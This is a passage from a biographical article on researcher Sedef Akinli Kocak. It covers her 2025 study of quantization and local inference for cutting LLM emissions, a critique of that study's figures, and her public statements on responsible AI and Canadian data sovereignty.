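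The format has changed since the NLP project, in which participants spent up to a year training models. For another bootcamp planned for summer 2026, on forecasting, the Vector Institute offered companies working code to adapt. Participants would build agents that combine numerical data with sources such as news and earnings reports, test the agents on past events and check whether they predict better than ordinary statistical methods.

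## Energy use and responsible AI: her 2025 study and public statements

In April 2025, Akinli Kocak returned to the subject of her doctorate, the energy that software uses, in a study of large language models. Its authors, in order, were Khan, Motie, Akinli Kocak and Raza. They examined whether two existing techniques, quantization and local inference, could cut the carbon emissions from running these models without making the answers worse. The references include three of her earlier papers on sustainable software, so she probably contributed the expertise in that area.

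The study is about inference, the use of a model after training. Producing one answer takes far less energy than training, but a popular model produces billions of answers. *Towards Green AI*, a University of Waterloo master's thesis (Basta, 2026), cites an estimate that annual emissions from inference are already 25 times the total from training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

### Quantization and local inference

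Computers usually store each of a model's parameters in 16 or 32 bits. Quantization rounds the parameters to a coarser scale that needs fewer bits. The 2025 study used 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values.

In the simplest version, software divides each parameter by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose the parameters in one part of a model lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and the available whole numbers run from −7 to 7. The scale factor is then 1.4 ÷ 14, or 0.1. A parameter of 0.33 becomes 3, which stands for 0.3 in the model's calculations. Rounding causes small errors like this throughout the model, so developers have to check that it still works well.

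In return, the model becomes much smaller. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 3.5 at 4 bits. The processor then fetches less data from memory, which saves time and energy.

A model of that size also fits on an ordinary laptop, so users can run it on their own machines instead of in a remote data centre, which is called local inference. Whether this saves energy depends on the hardware, because a data centre's chips draw more power but can serve many people at once.

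### The experiment

Using a laptop, the team had five small models each label the sentiment of 5,842 financial texts as positive, neutral or negative and give reasons. Two specialists then assessed whether the labels were correct, whether the reasoning was clear and whether it matched the label. They found that it did in most cases, but some errors were basic. A model labelled a text neutral even though it was about investors' disappointment hitting a share price. A model also labelled a factual sentence about a Finnish inventor positive because it mentioned awards.

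The team calculated emissions with the formula CF = E × α, where CF is the carbon footprint, E is the energy used and α is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. For example, if a power grid emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, a task that uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours has a footprint of 0.012 kg.

That was the footprint of Llama 3.2, Meta's model, before the changes. Afterwards it was 0.005 kg, a cut of about 58%. Mistral's fell from 0.020 to 0.015 kg, or 25%. If α stays the same, energy use falls by the same percentages. With both techniques in place, the five models performed as follows:

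| Model | Accuracy | Emissions (kg of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84% | 0.007 |
| Qwen | 81% | 0.004 |
| Mistral | 70% | 0.015 |
| Llava-Llama 3 | 54% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48% | 0.005 |

Accuracy rose slightly for all five models, but the differences between models were much larger, so the choice of model could matter more than the optimisation. Replacing the optimised Mistral with the optimised Qwen would cut emissions by a further 73% and raise accuracy by 11 points. Llama 3.2 had a large percentage saving but mislabelled about half the texts, so it would be a poor choice for this task however little energy it used.

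### How reliable the savings are

The team reports its largest saving as 45% in the abstract and 55% in the discussion, but the results for Llama 3.2 give a saving of 58%. The emissions figures have only three decimal places, so rounding could explain the difference between 55% and 58%, but not the 45% figure.

A bigger problem is that the "after" results combine quantization with local inference, so they don't show how much either technique saved. The team acknowledges that other factors, such as caching (reusing stored results), may also have affected the outcome, and leaves experiments that change one factor at a time to future work.

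The rise in accuracy is another reason for caution, because quantization discards information and shouldn't normally improve a model. The small gains could be due to chance, or something else may have changed between the two runs.

Phi's results are also odd. Its precision, the share of its labels that were correct, is 100%, but its accuracy is 84%, which is possible only if Phi failed to give a usable label for about one text in six. The exact versions of two models are also uncertain, because the results table lists "Phi 3.2" and "Mistral-small" while the references cite reports on Phi-3 and Mistral 7B.

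Basta's thesis, from October 2026, tests quantization alone more thoroughly. Basta compared ten quantization methods on five models and four NVIDIA GPUs, measuring energy use against the same model at 32 bits. The best methods used 8 bits, and on short outputs they cut energy use to as little as a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. The savings would usually be smaller in practice, since developers commonly run models at 16 bits already.

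Most of the 4-bit methods saved less, and less consistently, because current chips have limited support for 4-bit arithmetic. One exception, GPTQ, did well on tasks with longer answers.

Basta also found that savings depend on the task. A model processes its whole input at once, in large calculations that quantization speeds up well. It then generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, in much smaller calculations, so fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the chip, makes up more of the total. Savings were therefore greatest with long inputs and short outputs. Larger batches of requests added only modest gains.

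The examples published in the 2025 study are short texts, and the models wrote out reasons as well as labels. In Basta's results, quantization saved more energy on other kinds of tasks. The thesis doesn't contradict the laptop results, because the two experiments used very different hardware. But a company couldn't assume savings of 25% or 58% on its own system and would have to measure them. Basta found that energy use closely followed running time, so timing a model gives a good first estimate.

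### From measurements to policy

In the 2025 study, Akinli Kocak and her co-authors also call for companies to disclose their models' carbon emissions, for labels showing a model's lifetime footprint, and for energy-efficiency certificates. They regard current international rules as fragmented and note that OECD and UNESCO initiatives are mostly non-binding. They suggest scheduling AI work for times when the power grid is cleaner, which would lower α without changing the model.

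The proposals don't depend on the exact size of the savings. If anything, the inconsistent figures support the case for standard measurements. The authors don't specify who would check the disclosures or what a certificate would require.

The study leaves out the rebound effect that Akinli Kocak had warned about in 2013. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) argues that the debate over AI and the climate concentrates on direct effects, such as data centres' energy use, and neglects effects such as rebound. The laptop experiment used a fixed number of texts, so it couldn't detect a rebound. Llama 3.2's saving would disappear if lower costs led a company to use the model 2.4 times as much.

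### The podcast interview

Akinli Kocak raised the rebound effect in public a year before the study, on mobileLIVE's *Behind the Growth*, a podcast for business and technology leaders. In the 22 February 2024 episode, she said that anyone assessing sustainability should look at five dimensions and three orders of effect, the scheme from her earlier research. mobileLIVE's *The Transformative Power of AI in Sustainability* quotes her as asking about the immediate effect and "the rebound effect when we use those systems".

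The podcast's summary is less reliable than the quotation. Behind the Growth's *Sedef Akinli Kocak on The Transformative Power of AI in Sustainability* gives the fifth dimension as "institutional", but her papers give it as "individual". It also says the power consumed in training creates a rebound effect. In her papers, that power is a direct effect, and a rebound is the extra use that follows an efficiency gain. The summary's writer may have introduced both errors.

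She spoke about how AI can save energy as well as consume it. Vector and the telecommunications company TELUS had worked on a system to reduce energy use in data centres. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good decisions and penalties for bad ones. According to mobileLIVE, she said a pilot had cut a small data centre's annual energy consumption by around 12%. The article doesn't give the pilot's length or the AI system's own energy use, so the net saving is unclear. She also mentioned work with companies on using satellite images to identify climate risks.

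On responsible AI, she mostly repeated her employer's position. Vector Institute (2023) had published six trust and safety principles the previous June:

- AI should benefit humans and the planet.
- It should reflect democratic values.
- It must respect people's privacy and security.
- It should stay robust, secure and safe throughout its life.
- Organisations should disclose enough for people to understand and challenge its results.
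- Organisations should be accountable for the systems they use.

The published accounts of the episode list the first four principles in almost the same words as the institute. They omit disclosure and accountability from their lists, although mobileLIVE separately calls transparency and accountability "paramount" in its article. The interview shows that she promoted the principles, but not that she helped write them.

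### Trust and Canadian control

Her remarks to Toronto Global are closer to an argument of her own. In *The Vector Effect*, she said that Canada's early national AI strategy had given it a strong reputation for responsible AI, and that it should now use that reputation to work on practical problems such as transparency, bias and public trust. She wanted to help organisations "operationalize ethics from day one", which means considering ethical problems while they design a system, before it causes harm. Her work on the Sustainability Awareness Framework also emphasised acting early.

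Toronto Global's *The Ethical Advantage* quotes her again. She expected AI to be "embedded everywhere" within a few years and said people must be able to trust it wherever they encounter it. Several of her comments closely match those in the first article, so both probably draw on the same interview.

The second article is probably from late 2025, because it mentions a conference in October 2025 and refers to 2026 as still to come. It gives her title as director of professional development. If that title was current, she moved to applied AI projects between late 2025 and May 2026.

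She was most specific about foreign partners, telling Toronto Global that collaboration should strengthen "our talent base, our computing power, and our data sovereignty". Data sovereignty is a country's ability to keep data under its own laws and control. In the second article, she said that global partnerships must build rather than diminish Canadian capabilities.

Vector's own funding shows why this is difficult. Its top sponsors include Google and NVIDIA, American companies that also compete for AI researchers and sell much of the computing Canadian organisations use. Akinli Kocak didn't explain what terms would stop a partnership from weakening Canada's position, or how to tell whether one had. Toronto Global, an investment agency, doesn't press her on either point in its articles.

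### The workshop on responsible language models

Her most direct work on the safe use of LLMs was helping to organise the Responsible Language Models (ReLM) workshop, held at a major AI conference in Vancouver in early 2024. The 12 organisers also included Raza, her co-author on the 2025 study, and Faiza Khattak, the researcher Manulife had hired after Vector's NLP project. The organisers listed bias, leaks of private data, false or misleading output, copyright and environmental impact among the problems with language models.

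The workshop had 68 registered attendees and accepted 21 papers, according to AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 4* (2024). Gormely (2024) reports in *Standardized protocols are key to the responsible deployment of language models* that the panel agreed that language models need standard protocols. The five panellists came from Google, Microsoft, Roche, Borealis AI and Michigan State University.

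The organisers' published aims already included promoting policies for such protocols before companies deployed models, so the panel's agreement is weaker evidence of an independent consensus than it first appears. Akinli Kocak put her name to this aim along with the other organisers. In supporting common rules before deployment, she went further than in her interviews, where she talked about what each organisation should do. Neither account of the workshop specifies what the protocols would test or who would enforce them.

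### Questions her statements leave open

Akinli Kocak's statements are mainly about organisations' current use of AI: how much energy it takes, whether people can trust it, how it handles their data and who controls it. She names bias and transparency as problems but doesn't say how to measure them or what a company should do when a fairer system costs more or works less well.

Her published remarks don't discuss catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Vector has taken a public position on catastrophic risk. After Geoffrey Hinton, its chief scientific adviser, warned about the misuse of generative AI in May 2023, Vector Institute (2023) responded that it would be unhelpful either to ignore the risks or to pause all AI research. In the introduction to its principles the following month, Vector referred to both short-term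 and existential risks. She repeated some of the principles on a podcast, but that doesn't show what she thinks about those risks.
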